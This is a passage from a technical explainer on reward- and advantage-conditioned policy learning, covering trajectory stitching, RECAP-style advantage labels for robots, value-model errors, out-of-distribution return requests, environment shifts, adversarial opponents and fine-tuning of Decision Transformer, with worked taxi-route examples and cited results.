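A lack of stitching only partly explains the zeros. Emmons and colleagues did far better in the medium and large mazes by cloning only the successful runs, so Decision Transformer failed even to reproduce successes that were in the data. Every method's scores are also somewhat inflated because they are the best from each training run. In a cleaner test, on datasets that Ghugare and colleagues built to require stitching, GCReinSL improved both Decision Transformer and the feedforward network in every point-maze and ant-maze task, and it generally beat the added goals.

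Value-based methods have limits too. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry boxes between adjacent quarters of a grid, then tested them on carrying boxes to the diagonal quarter. An agent that learned values step by step was almost perfect with one box but failed every time with four. It often moved one box on too early, which produced an arrangement it had never seen.

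In a second test, the agents trained on moving some of the boxes and then had to move all of them. Test runs could reach only familiar arrangements, and several agents that learned values from complete outcomes did well despite having no explicit stitching mechanism. Larger networks narrowed the remaining gap for both kinds of agent. This seems to conflict with Ghugare and colleagues' finding about extra layers, but these agents gathered their own data and chose actions by comparing values, while Decision Transformer imitates a fixed dataset.

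Most stitching methods have also relied on compact state descriptions, such as coordinates, or on information that a real robot wouldn't have. *NEEDLEWORK* (October 2026) applies stitching to richer robot data by adding short bridges between recorded segments. A learned model first checks that the robot's actions could physically complete each bridge, which a simple distance measure doesn't test.

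## Conditioning on advantage instead of return

A return label reflects everything that happened after an action, including luck and later mistakes. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues found that the advantage is a better label. It comes closer to measuring the action itself because it compares the result with the policy's average from the same situation. Since 2025, several robotics teams have built on this idea, using a separate model to estimate how good each recorded action was. The policy then trains with a yes-or-no label for whether the estimate was above a threshold, and at run time the user always sets the label to "yes".

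### Judging one action at a time

The separate model is called a *value model*. Given a situation, it predicts the return from there to the end, averaged over the ways the behaviour policy might continue. The estimated advantage of an action is

$$A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is the value model's prediction, $r$ is the reward at each step and $N$ is the lookahead, the number of steps between the two predictions.

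Suppose a taxi drive has three legs and the passenger misses the train. With a lookahead of one leg, the advantages are:

| Leg | Predicted minutes left, before | Minutes taken | Predicted minutes left, after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 6 | 14 | +5 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 8 | −6 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 0 | −1 |

The drive took 27 minutes, two more than predicted, so the advantages add up to −2. A success token would mark all three turnings as part of a failure, but the advantage label marks the first as good because six minutes of driving cut the predicted remaining time by eleven. The prediction for a place averages over every logged drive through it, so an action also gets credit for reaching a place where other drives went well. This is a limited form of stitching.

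The value model can average out luck too, if it makes its second prediction before the luck is revealed. In the level-crossing example, drives over the crossing average 39 minutes and ring-road drives take 20, so the predicted time at the junction is 29.5 minutes. Two minutes down the road to the crossing, before the barrier is visible, the predicted remaining time is 37 minutes. Every drive over the crossing therefore gets an advantage of −9.5, including the fast ones, and a model prompted for a good action takes the ring road.

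If the lookahead instead runs all the way to the station, the lucky 15-minute drives get an advantage of +14.5. They make up 100 of the 600 drives labelled as good, so the model takes the crossing 17% of the time and its drives average 23 minutes. That is much better than the 39 minutes from asking for a 15-minute drive. A long lookahead lets luck affect the label more, while a short one relies more on the value model being right.

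### From the label to a better policy

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, explain why such a label improves a policy. They start from a reference policy $\hat\pi$, which in practice is the behaviour policy, and multiply each action's probability by a weight $f$ that never falls as the advantage rises:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \hat\pi(a \mid s)\, f(A(s, a))$$

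The symbol $\propto$ means that the weighted probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Frans and colleagues prove that the new policy's average return is at least as high as the reference policy's. In each situation, the weights favour actions with higher expected returns, so reweighting cannot lower the average expected return of the chosen action. A standard theorem extends this result from single decisions to the whole task.

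Bayes' rule makes it unnecessary to calculate $f$ for every possible action. Let $o$ stand for the label "good", and let $f$ be proportional to the chance that an action gets that label. The earlier formula for conditioning then gives

$$\frac{P(o \mid s, a)}{P(o \mid s)} = \frac{\hat\pi(a \mid s, o)}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}$$

One network can learn both parts of the right-hand side, which are the action's probability with the label and without it. The training program just has to hide the label in some of the examples (10% in this case). Raising the ratio to a power $w$, called the *guidance weight*, gives

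$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \hat\pi(a \mid s) \left(\frac{\hat\pi(a \mid s, o)}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}\right)^w$$

A weight of 0 gives behaviour cloning, a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and higher weights exaggerate the label's effect. At the first taxi junction, conditioning on success raised the back street's share from 20% to 60%. A weight of 2 raises it to 90% and a weight of 3 to 98%. When there is only one decision to make, these higher weights have the same effect as a second and third round of conditioning, but they require no new drives or retraining.

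The technique comes from image generators, where it is called classifier-free guidance. It suits robots because many robot policies now produce movements in much the same way as those generators produce pictures, by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. At each step the network gives a direction of change, once with the label and once without, and the program combines them:

$$\text{direction} = \text{unlabelled} + w \times (\text{labelled} - \text{unlabelled})$$

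Frans and colleagues compared weights of 1 and 3 on 24 simulated tasks, using a goal as the label. The higher weight raised the success rate on 17 tasks and lowered it on three. On a task of moving a cube using camera images, success rose from 13% to 37%, but many of the other changes were small. Returns generally improved as the weight increased, then sometimes fell, probably because the policy had moved too far from the data.

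The theorem guarantees a policy at least as good as the reference, but it doesn't guarantee any particular return. If the firm's drivers average 40 minutes, a model that averages 39 satisfies the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the advantages are perfectly accurate and that the network reproduces the probabilities exactly. Since the label no longer specifies a return, there is no target to check calibration against.

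### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Suppose drivers can choose among three routes that always take the same time. The average drive in the log takes 26 minutes.

| Route | Minutes | Share of log | Advantage | Share if "good" means above 0 | Share if "good" means above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 30 | 50% | −4 | 0% | 0% |
| Back street | 24 | 40% | +2 | 80% | 0% |
| Tunnel | 14 | 10% | +12 | 20% | 100% |

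With the threshold at zero, a route that saves two minutes gets the same label as one that saves twelve. The conditioned model stops taking the ring road but keeps choosing the other two routes in their old proportions, so its drives average 22 minutes when they could take 14.

In theory, a higher guidance weight doesn't help, because the label gives each action a weight of 1 or 0, and raising those to a power changes nothing. Frans and colleagues point this out, but found that changing the guidance weight could still improve results in practice. One likely reason is that real advantage estimates are noisy. If noise sometimes pushes the back street's estimate below zero but almost never the tunnel's, the tunnel gets the good label more often, and the guidance weight can amplify that difference.

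Raising the threshold to 5 solves the problem in this example but leaves only a tenth of the drives with the good label. It also widens "bad" to cover the back street as well as the ring road. Korbak and colleagues' strict cut-off for toxic text had the same effect.

A second round of training has a similar effect even with the same threshold. Once the average drive takes 22 minutes, the back street's advantage is −2, and the next model would always take the tunnel. Whether an action is labeled good therefore depends on how well the policy that produced the data performed.

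### How RECAP trains a robot

*$\pi^*_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies advantage conditioning to robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make coffee. The model, also called $\pi^*_{0.6}$, is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It is trained with RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies".

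Every step costs the robot one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty at the end, so the return mostly measures how quickly the robot finishes. The value model learns from the returns that followed each situation. It divides the range of possible returns into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. The value is the average over the bins, weighted by probability. If a half-folded shirt usually leads to either a quick finish or a failure, the model can give a high probability to both. Amin and colleagues say that this method is less optimal than the usual methods for valuing actions from older data, but simple and highly reliable.

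The lookahead is 50 steps, about one second at the robots' control rate. During initial training on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, it runs to the end of each recording instead. That requires only one prediction per action but makes the advantages noisier.

The policy receives the label as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before it generates its movements. Training omits the label 30% of the time. Each task has its own threshold, which makes about 30% of the demonstration data positive at first and about 40% of the robot's own attempts positive later. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, the team set the threshold so that only about 10% was positive.

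During some attempts, a human operator can take over and correct the robot. RECAP labels all corrective actions as positive, whatever the value model predicts, on the assumption that experts make good corrections. But Amin and colleagues acknowledge that corrections vary in quality and can't improve subtle things such as speed. Labeling them all as positive could also bring back the confusion between quality and source, if the model partly learns that "positive" means "move like the operator".

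Training starts with demonstrations of the chosen task, all labelled positive, and then repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, with or without human corrections, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded.
2. The value model trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. The policy trains on the same data, with new labels from the updated value model.

In each round, both models restart from their pretrained versions, which the team found helped prevent gradual drift. The reference policy is a mixture of human demonstrations and all earlier attempts. The theorem therefore compares the new policy with that mixture and doesn't guarantee that each round will improve on the one before.

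### Why the team moved the threshold

Frans and colleagues kept the threshold at zero and adjusted the guidance weight after training. Amin and colleagues mostly adjusted the threshold instead of the guidance weight, and they give two reasons.

First, high weights made the robot's movements too aggressive. Suppose taxi drivers press the accelerator to 4 out of 10 on average, and to 6 when the label is positive. If both sets of presses follow bell curves of the same width, a weight of 3 moves the average to 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, which is fully pressed. Few drivers in the log drove like that, so the log contains little evidence that it works. Raising the threshold instead of the weight makes the model imitate the best-rated actions in the log.

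The second reason is that guidance changes the continuous movements, which the model refines from noise, but not the parts of the output that the model generates one token at a time.

The threshold's drawback is that changing it requires retraining, while a user can change the guidance weight at any time. Amin and colleagues ran most of their tests with a weight of 1 and recommend weights of 1.5 to 2.5 where extra guidance helps.

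### Results on laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with the version trained only on demonstrations. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the final model had more than twice as many successes per hour and about half the failure rate. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, and it made espresso for 13 hours straight.

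Three of the experiments used two rounds of new data:

| Task | New attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with | Twice as many successes per hour |
| Folding a T-shirt with its collar up | 600, without corrections | 97% success rate |

Successes per hour on the box task fell in the first round and then doubled in the second, which the theorem allows. The collar task tested whether RECAP could remove a specific mistake. The shirt started in a position that often led the earlier model to fold it incorrectly, and the robot learned to avoid that mistake using only its own attempts.

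The team also trained policies on the same T-shirt data with two other methods, PPO and advantage-weighted regression. Both fell far short of RECAP and barely improved on the model trained from demonstrations. PPO was stable only when the team tightly restricted how much the policy could change, probably because it normally relies on newly collected attempts. Weighted regression produced a fairly reliable but slow policy. The comparison isn't entirely even, because both alternatives started from a model pretrained without advantage labels.

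These experiments give stronger evidence that the whole procedure works than they give about the effect of the label, because the main comparisons don't include $\pi^*_{0.6}$ conditioned on the negative label or a model trained on the same data without labels.

### Tests of a graded label

Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, carried out both of those tests on a related method. Their label is a number from 0 to 1. Successful runs and corrections get 1, and the mistakes that led to a correction get 0. In a run that failed completely, the label starts at an estimate of how much progress the robot made and falls towards zero:

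$$v_t = V \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)^3$$

Here $V$ is the estimated progress, $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the length of the run. If the progress estimate is 0.8, the label is 0.34 a quarter of the way through and 0.1 at the halfway point. The method keeps the early part of a failed run, which is often sound, without evaluating each action in it. But the label depends only on how late an action came, so it can mark a good late action as bad.

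On a towel-folding task, the robot succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts with the advantage label set to 1 and in 14 of 30 with it set to 0, a difference of 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 51). In a comparison with only ten attempts each, the robot succeeded seven times when trained with the label and twice when trained on the same data without it.

Liufu and colleagues also compared their method with RECAP, giving both the same base model, number of training steps and amount of recovery data. The table shows average success rates for pouring water and folding a towel. In the disturbed tests, a person interfered once during each attempt, for example by moving an object.

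| Recovery data | Test | RECAP | RePO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 episodes | Undisturbed | 55% | 40% |
| 50 episodes | Disturbed | 30% | 30% |
| 100 episodes | Undisturbed | 75% | 70% |
| 100 episodes | Disturbed | 60% | 65% |

With ten attempts per task, a gap of five points is a single attempt, so the results with 100 episodes are effectively a tie. The official RECAP code wasn't available, so the team used an open-source reproduction and tested only its offline training, without the repeated rounds. The training data also differed. RECAP's came from the robot's ordinary attempts, in which serious failures were less common, while for RePO-VLA the team deliberately caused failures and recorded corrections. That may explain why RePO-VLA did relatively better when someone disturbed the robot. Liufu and colleagues conclude that neither method dominates.

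### When the value model is wrong

A value model can fail by fitting its training data too well. Suppose it has memorized the three-leg taxi drive. It then predicts exactly 27 minutes at the start, 21 after the first leg and 9 after the second, and every advantage is zero:

$$-6 - 21 + 27 = 0, \qquad -12 - 9 + 21 = 0, \qquad -9 - 0 + 9 = 0$$

The model already predicts the outcome of the drive accurately, so no turn appears better or worse than expected. Small errors in its predictions then determine which actions get the positive label.

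In *SimPT*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem in their own version of RECAP. In one recording, the predicted value rose before the robot's gripper had closed on the object, as if the grasp were already certain to work. They split the recordings into five groups, scored each group with a value model trained on the other four, and smoothed out rapid fluctuations in the predictions. After these changes, the predicted value in that recording rose mainly while the gripper was closing.

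These changes raised the success rate on seven simulated tasks from 76.5% to 79.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.4 points for the gain. When a real robot had to plug in a network cable, the new version succeeded in 24 of 25 cases, including all 18 that the old version had solved. Both versions trained the policy the same way, so the improvement came from better labels.

More independent data doesn't correct a value model's systematic errors. Liufu and colleagues tested a different model that estimates progress from video, and its estimates sometimes indicated progress just after the robot had failed. A scene can still look half finished after an object has slipped, so a policy trained on such estimates may imitate the actions that caused the slip. On the towel task, a method that used the model's estimates to choose which actions to imitate succeeded in 50% of undisturbed tests,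 but only 20% of tests in which someone disturbed the robot.

### Whether the value model is worth having

Simpler methods have beaten RECAP in two comparisons from October 2026. In their simulated tests, Wang and colleagues compared it with HG-DAgger, which just imitates expert corrections. They also varied how a program chose the points in failed attempts from which an expert would take over:

| Method | Success with better-chosen corrections | Success with corrections from regular intervals |
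|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| RECAP | 76.5% | 66.6% |
| HG-DAgger | 82.1% | 80.2% |

RECAP depended much more on the choice of corrections, and with the poorer set it did no better than training on demonstrations alone. The expert in these tests was a motion-planning program, and the data included only corrections that led to success. Such corrections are good examples to imitate, which favours HG-DAgger. Imitation would have less of an advantage if the corrections were poor or the goal were to work faster than the expert.

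*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) compares RECAP with FERT, a method that has no value model, on five tasks with real robots. When a robot fails, a program searches the successful runs for moments that resemble the last few seconds before the failure, and the policy trains more often on what the robots did in those moments. FERT averaged 97.3%, RECAP about 86%, and the policy both started from 81.0%.

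On a phone-packaging task, RECAP scored 75.0%, below the starting policy's 79.2%, but with 120 attempts each the difference could easily be chance. RECAP also got only one round of training on a fixed dataset, while FERT kept collecting new attempts with updated policies. In a smaller phone-packaging test with 16 robots, FERT scored 86.7% when it searched for relevant successes and 64.2% when it trained on all successful runs equally.

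Other successors keep the value model but give the policy more information or practice. *GigaBrain-0.5M\** (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and conditions the policy on the predicted future and its value. *RISE* (2026) lets the policy practise inside a world model, which reduces the need for real attempts.

Asking for a positive advantage doesn't help a robot discover new approaches, since it favours actions the policy already takes. Amin and colleagues say their robot finds new solutions only through random variation and human intervention. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds tokens that stand for ways of doing a task instead of levels of quality. It groups human demonstrations by similarity and gives each group a token. In the clothes-folding data, demonstrators in one group straighten the garment first, while those in another smooth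 it after folding. The policy practises with different tokens, and a second network learns which one suits each starting situation.

On four real tasks, this raised the average success rate by 6.25 percentage points over the training framework that Kong and colleagues built their method on. Each task had 20 attempts, so the gain averages a little more than one extra success per task.

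## Requests and situations outside the training data

A model that follows its return label well on tasks like those in its training data can still fail elsewhere. The user may request a return that no recorded trajectory reached, or make a familiar request in a situation the data don't cover. The environment may also change so that actions that once earned a high return no longer do.

### What the training loss constrains

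Suppose a log holds 1,000 runs of a racing game, with scores from 20 to 60. In each run, the player chooses only how hard to press the accelerator, on a scale from 0 to 10. Players pressed it to 4 in the runs that scored 40 and to 6 in the runs that scored 60. Training minimises the average squared difference between the model's setting and the recorded one. The table shows how much that average rises if the model's setting for one requested score is off by 2.

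| Requested score | Runs with that score | Increase in the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Training therefore constrains the response to 40 strongly, the response to 60 weakly, and the response to 100 not at all. At a request of 100, one model might continue the trend and press to 10, another might level off at 6, and a third might press to 1, all with the same training loss. Even the ideal model's response is undefined, because conditioning divides by the probability of the requested return, which is zero here.

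Extrapolation sometimes works. On Seaquest, for example, Decision Transformer followed requests for returns higher than any in its training data. Success depends on the network's architecture and on randomness in training.

### How two architectures respond to impossible requests

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested Decision Transformer and the feedforward network from Emmons and colleagues on the Walker robot, using requested returns above the best recorded return. On the medium and medium-expert data, both models' scores stayed level. On the medium-replay data, where most trajectories have low returns, the feedforward network's score dropped quickly once the requested return passed a certain point, while Decision Transformer's stayed level.

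They suspected that Decision Transformer copes with unfamiliar returns because its attention can ignore them. To test this, they combined the return and the state into a single input at each step, so that the model could not attend to one without the other. The score then followed the requested return more closely, and it fell quickly once the request left the range of the training data. This supports their explanation, though a network can still learn to ignore the return within a combined input.

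Decision Transformer's steadiness is thus partly insensitivity. If a model can ignore an impossible request, it can ignore a possible one too.

### Teaching the model what to do with a high request

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, CWBC, has two parts. The first gives high-return trajectories more weight in training. A program sorts the trajectories into 20 bins by return and draws from each bin with a probability proportional to

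$$\frac{f_b}{f_b + \lambda} \times \exp\left(-\frac{r^* - \bar r_b}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $f_b$ is the bin's share of all trajectories, $\bar r_b$ is its average return and $r^*$ is the best return in the data. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and $\kappa$ to the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. If that gap is 10 in the racing log, the bin with two runs at 60 gets a weight of 0.17 and the bin with 200 runs at 40 gets 0.13. The two best runs together receive more training than the 200 ordinary ones. That makes the response to 60 firmer, but it still rests on two runs.

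The second part, a conservative penalty, supplies the missing examples. It takes trajectories in the top 5% and raises their requested return by a random amount, to at least the best return in the data. Training then penalizes the model if its action under the raised request differs from the recorded one. A run that scored 58 with the accelerator at 5.8 becomes an example of what to do when the user asks for 80 or 100. The model learns to answer an impossible request with the best recorded behaviour, which is safer than an arbitrary action but does not bring the score closer to 100. In the robot experiments, the raised requests extended about 3,460 points above the best recorded return, so requests beyond that range still required extrapolation.

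The table shows scores when the request was always the expert return, whatever the data contained.

| Data | Feedforward | Feedforward with CWBC | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
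| Average of all nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

Nearly two thirds of the feedforward network's gain came from the two HalfCheetah datasets in the table, where the expert request had made it collapse. On the medium dataset, the penalty alone raised the score from 16.2 to 40.7, while reweighting alone lowered it to 4.0. The Hopper row also shows that a model with a steady response is not always the better one, since Decision Transformer scored far below the feedforward network there.

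In the ant mazes, where every return is 0 or 1, a user can't request a higher return than the data contain. The penalty left the feedforward network's average success rate at about 18%, but reweighting raised it to 29%. A model with two reward tokens is similar because both tokens occur in training, so the danger is that one of them is rare.

A simpler precaution is to cap the request at the best recorded return. Nguyen and colleagues found that no single cap suited the feedforward network. A cap at 80% of the best return worked best on Walker's medium data, while 100% worked best on the other two Walker datasets. They also object that a cap rules out improving on the data. On the Atari game Qbert, they requested five times the best recorded score, and the network with CWBC scored far above anything in its data. Its score was only 19.1 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100, compared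 with −0.4 without CWBC.

Value estimates can also determine how a model responds to a very high request. Yang and Zhang prove that, as the requested return grows without limit, an idealized version of their Q-ALIGN DT chooses the action with the highest estimated value. The proof assumes that the data cover every possible action. If they don't, the model may choose an action that isn't in the data because its value was estimated wrongly.

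### A familiar request in an unfamiliar situation

Suppose the taxi firm starts serving a suburb 40 minutes from the station. Its log contains many 20-minute drives, so a return of −20 is a familiar request, but no drive from the suburb could achieve it. The model's reliability depends on how often the request and the situation occur together in the log. A success token avoids this problem, because "catch the train" is still a sensible request from the suburb, but the model has no examples of which roads lead to success there.

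Using a model in situations outside its training data can reduce its skill, the token's control over its performance, or both. If the taxi model's success rate fell from 40% to 25% under the high token and from 15% to 10% under the low token, it would be a worse driver, but the token would still work. If both rates were 20%, the choice of token would no longer affect the success rate.

Most generalization tests measure only skill. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. It trains Decision Transformer and other methods on recorded play from 200 levels of each game, then tests them on unseen levels. Repeating the test with a low requested return would also show whether Decision Transformer's scores follow the request.

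Decision Transformer did poorly on Ghugare and colleagues' new pairings of start and goal, which suggests how hard unfamiliar combinations can be. Even Q-ALIGN DT, which did transfer to speed-matching, needed trials in the new task.

### Missing and conflicting tokens

Even a prompt without the usual token can be an unfamiliar situation for a language model, and the effect depends on training. If the builder left the label out of some training examples, as Amin and colleagues did, the model falls back on behaviour cloning when the token is missing. A taxi model trained this way would catch half as many trains without the token as it would under the high token. If software dropped the token by accident, the loss of quality would look like ordinary poor performance.

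If every training example had a label, an unlabeled input is outside the training data, and the loss does not constrain the model's response to it. Cui and colleagues' model worked without a label, but much of its training text was unlabeled.

A token can also conflict with the text around it. Each may be common in the training data while the combination is rare. In the example of the developer with 500 runs from a strong model and 500 from a weak one, the weak model succeeded 10% of the time, so only 50 runs combine its style with success. Suppose someone gives the trained model a high token and a half-finished transcript in that style. If the transcript also contains a mistake from which only one run recovered, the model has a single example to learn from.

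When examples are that scarce, the text may well win, as negative prompts often did against Quark's positive token.

Quark did well on new story prompts, and Korbak and colleagues' models did well on adversarial prompts. Both evaluations compared differently trained models rather than the same model under different reward tokens, so they don't show whether the token itself still works on such prompts.

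### When the old actions stop working

A changed environment can reverse a token's effect as well as weaken it. Suppose roadworks slow the back street at the last junction, so that drivers who take it now catch the train 5% of the time instead of 60%. Lighter traffic on the ring road raises its success rate from 10% to 30%. The model still chooses routes in the old proportions.

| Token | Ring road | Back street | Trains caught before | Trains caught after |
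|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 60% | 40% | 15% |
| None | 80% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Low | 90% | 10% | 15% | 27.5% |

The high token now gives the worst result and the low token the best. The model responds to the tokens as it did before, so the high token still prompts actions that used to succeed.

If the firm has a few drives from after the roadworks, it can update the labels on the old ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Return Augmented Decision Transformer for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, replace each old return $g$ with the return that would be equally good for that action in the new environment:

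$$\psi(g) = \frac{g - \mu_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}} \times \sigma_{\text{new}} + \mu_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns that follow the action. If back-street drives used to average −20 with a standard deviation of 4, and now average −30 with a standard deviation of 6, an old drive of −16 is relabeled −24. That drive then no longer trains the model to take the back street when a user asks for −16.

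In practice, the team estimates the means with CQL and the standard deviation from the spread of estimated values across different actions in the same situation. The formula instead uses the spread of returns after one action, so the labels only roughly match what the theory requires.

The experiments combine a tenth of a standard dataset with a full dataset from an altered robot, and test the model on the standard robot. The table shows Decision Transformer's scores on Walker before any relabelling.

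| Training data | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the standard data | 67.3 | 34.5 | 107.2 |
| Plus data from a robot with a different body mass | 78.8 | 73.7 | 84.4 |
| Plus data from a robot with noisy movements | 71.1 | 58.3 | 115.7 |
| All the standard data | 79.7 | 68.5 | 108.6 |

On the medium-replay data, adding data from a robot with a different mass more than doubled the score, which more than made up for the shortage of standard data. On the medium-expert data, the same addition lowered the score by 23 points, perhaps because the small standard dataset already contained expert movements and the model learned movements suited to a different body from the extra data.

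Across three robots and 18 combinations of data and alteration, relabelling modestly raised Decision Transformer's average score, from 62.5 to 65.8, and improved 14 of the 18 scores. Every model had some data from the environment in which the team tested it, and a model with none could do much worse. The experiments also did not measure how closely returns follow requests.

Another option is to select the old data more carefully. In *Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift*, Wang, Hon and colleagues (2025) discard recorded fragments whose situations look unlike those in the new environment, then give more weight to steps that seem physically possible there. With advantage labels and a value estimate added, their model had the best overall results in tests with altered gravity, joints and body shapes.

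### Stronger opponents

When the environment includes an opponent, a high return in the data may reflect the opponent's mistakes. Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*. In their simplest game, the agent picks one of two actions and an opponent replies. Either action can earn 6 if the opponent replies badly, but against the best reply the first earns 0 and the second earns 1. Decision Transformer, conditioned on a return of 6, treats the two actions as equally good. ESPER, which labels actions with average returns, chooses the first because it has the higher average against the random opponent in the data.

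Asking for a lower return does not always help. Tang and colleagues also adapted Paster and colleagues' gambling example by replacing chance with an opponent. The safe option still returns 1, but the milder gamble now always loses 6. A model asked for a return of 1 still gambles a third of the time, so its expected return falls from about −0.17 to −1.33.

Their method, ARDT, labels each action with the return it would earn if the opponent replied as well as possible and the agent then played its best:

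$$\tilde Q(s, a) = \min_{\bar a}\left[r + \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s', a')\right]$$

Here $\bar a$ is the opponent's reply, $r$ the reward, $s'$ the situation that follows and $a'$ the agent's next action. The minimum and maximum cover only replies and actions that appear in the data, so an opponent that replies in a new way can still hold the agent to a lower return than the label. A Decision Transformer then trains on these labels in the usual way.

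In Connect Four, the agent moved first, and the requested return was always 1, meaning a win. The training data mixed games between good players with games between poor ones. An opponent that is "30% optimal" makes the best move 30% of the time and otherwise moves at random.

| Opponent in the test | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% optimal | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% optimal | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
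| 70% optimal | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% optimal | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

Given the same request throughout, Decision Transformer went from winning slightly more games than it lost to losing every game. ARDT took longer to decline but also lost every game to the perfect opponent, although the first player in Connect Four can always force a win. When Tang and colleagues made the labels as pessimistic as possible, ARDT played too conservatively against an opponent that made mistakes.

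They also tested simulated robots while one of eight trained adversaries interfered with the robot's movements. ARDT's worst result across the eight adversaries was better than Decision Transformer's on eight of nine datasets, but it was the best of the three methods on only five. For each method, the team tried several target returns and kept the best. A user who meets a new adversary usually can't do that, so these figures are probably optimistic. Tang and colleagues' labels also don't account for chance events. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) tries to do so for games with both opponents and randomness.

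### Checks before relying on a token in a new setting

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* discusses using a target return to manage a drone communications network, and warns that operators still need safety filters and checks of data coverage. For a reward token, the checks could go as follows:

1. **Count the matching examples.** Search the training data for situations like the new ones, and count how many led to the requested return or carried the requested token. If there are none, the model is extrapolating. For a numerical target, repeat the count for the remaining request partway through a run.
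2. **Run the same new tasks under the high token, the low token and no token.** After the roadworks, 100 drives under each token would put the high-low gap at about −12.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −24 to −1. That is barely enough to detect that the token has reversed, so a smaller test could easily miss it.
3. **Judge the outcomes independently.** A scorer that worked on the training data may fail in the new setting as well, and it would then hide the model's failure.
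4. **Change one thing at a time, in steps.** Try new routes before new roads, or make the opponent gradually stronger, and record where the gap starts to shrink.
5. **Break the input on purpose.** Remove the token, and try the high token after a history full of mistakes. If the model's behaviour gets much worse, the software around it should refuse to run without a token, or restart from a clean history.
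6. **Keep hard limits outside the model.** Cap numerical requests at a level the data support, and have a separate program block dangerous actions whatever the token.

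## Fine-tuning a reward-conditioned model

Developers often keep training a model after it has learned its reward labels, usually to improve its performance. They may use the model's own attempts, reinforcement learning, or ordinary examples without labels. Any of these can improve behaviour under the high-reward label while changing how the model responds to the labels.

### Learning from new attempts

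Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, extended Decision Transformer from a fixed log to new attempts. After the usual training, a program fills a store with the best trajectories from the log and repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts the task once, with a target of twice an expert's return.
2. The attempt replaces the oldest trajectory in the store, and its label becomes the return it actually earned.
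3. The model trains for 300 updates on trajectories from the store.

The model chooses its actions partly at random, and training keeps that randomness above a set minimum so that new attempts differ from old ones. Training also relabels each attempt with the return it actually earned. Suppose the Hopper robot is asked for 7,200 points and earns 2,000. Without relabelling, the model would learn from this attempt that mediocre hopping earns 7,200. When Zheng and colleagues left out relabelling, Hopper's returns soon stopped improving.

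Fine-tuning Online Decision Transformer on 200,000 new steps raised its average score on eight walking and running datasets from 69.4 to 75.6. The same amount of new data raised the average for IQL, a value-based method, from 74.0 to 74.7. More than 60% of Online Decision Transformer's gain came from Hopper's medium dataset, where its score rose from 67.0 to 97.5. Its scores on HalfCheetah hardly changed.

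### How a successful model stops responding to its target

Zheng and colleagues also varied the target return in Hopper before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the achieved return rose with the target until the target reached about 0.85 on their scale. After fine-tuning, it levelled off at a target of about 0.1. Higher targets made little difference, except that extremely high ones slightly lowered the return.

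Their explanation is that the model aims for the same high return in every new attempt, but each attempt is labelled with the return it earned. As the old trajectories leave the store, the model learns to associate these different returns with much the same behaviour.

As a simple example, suppose the taxi firm at the junction sends out all its cars under the high token, replaces the whole log with the new drives, labelled by outcome, and retrains the model. The table shows the trains caught by a model trained on each successive log.

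| Back street's share of the log | Under the high token | Under the low token | High-low gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (original log) | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| 60% | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| 90% | 59% | 50% | 9 points |
| 98% | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

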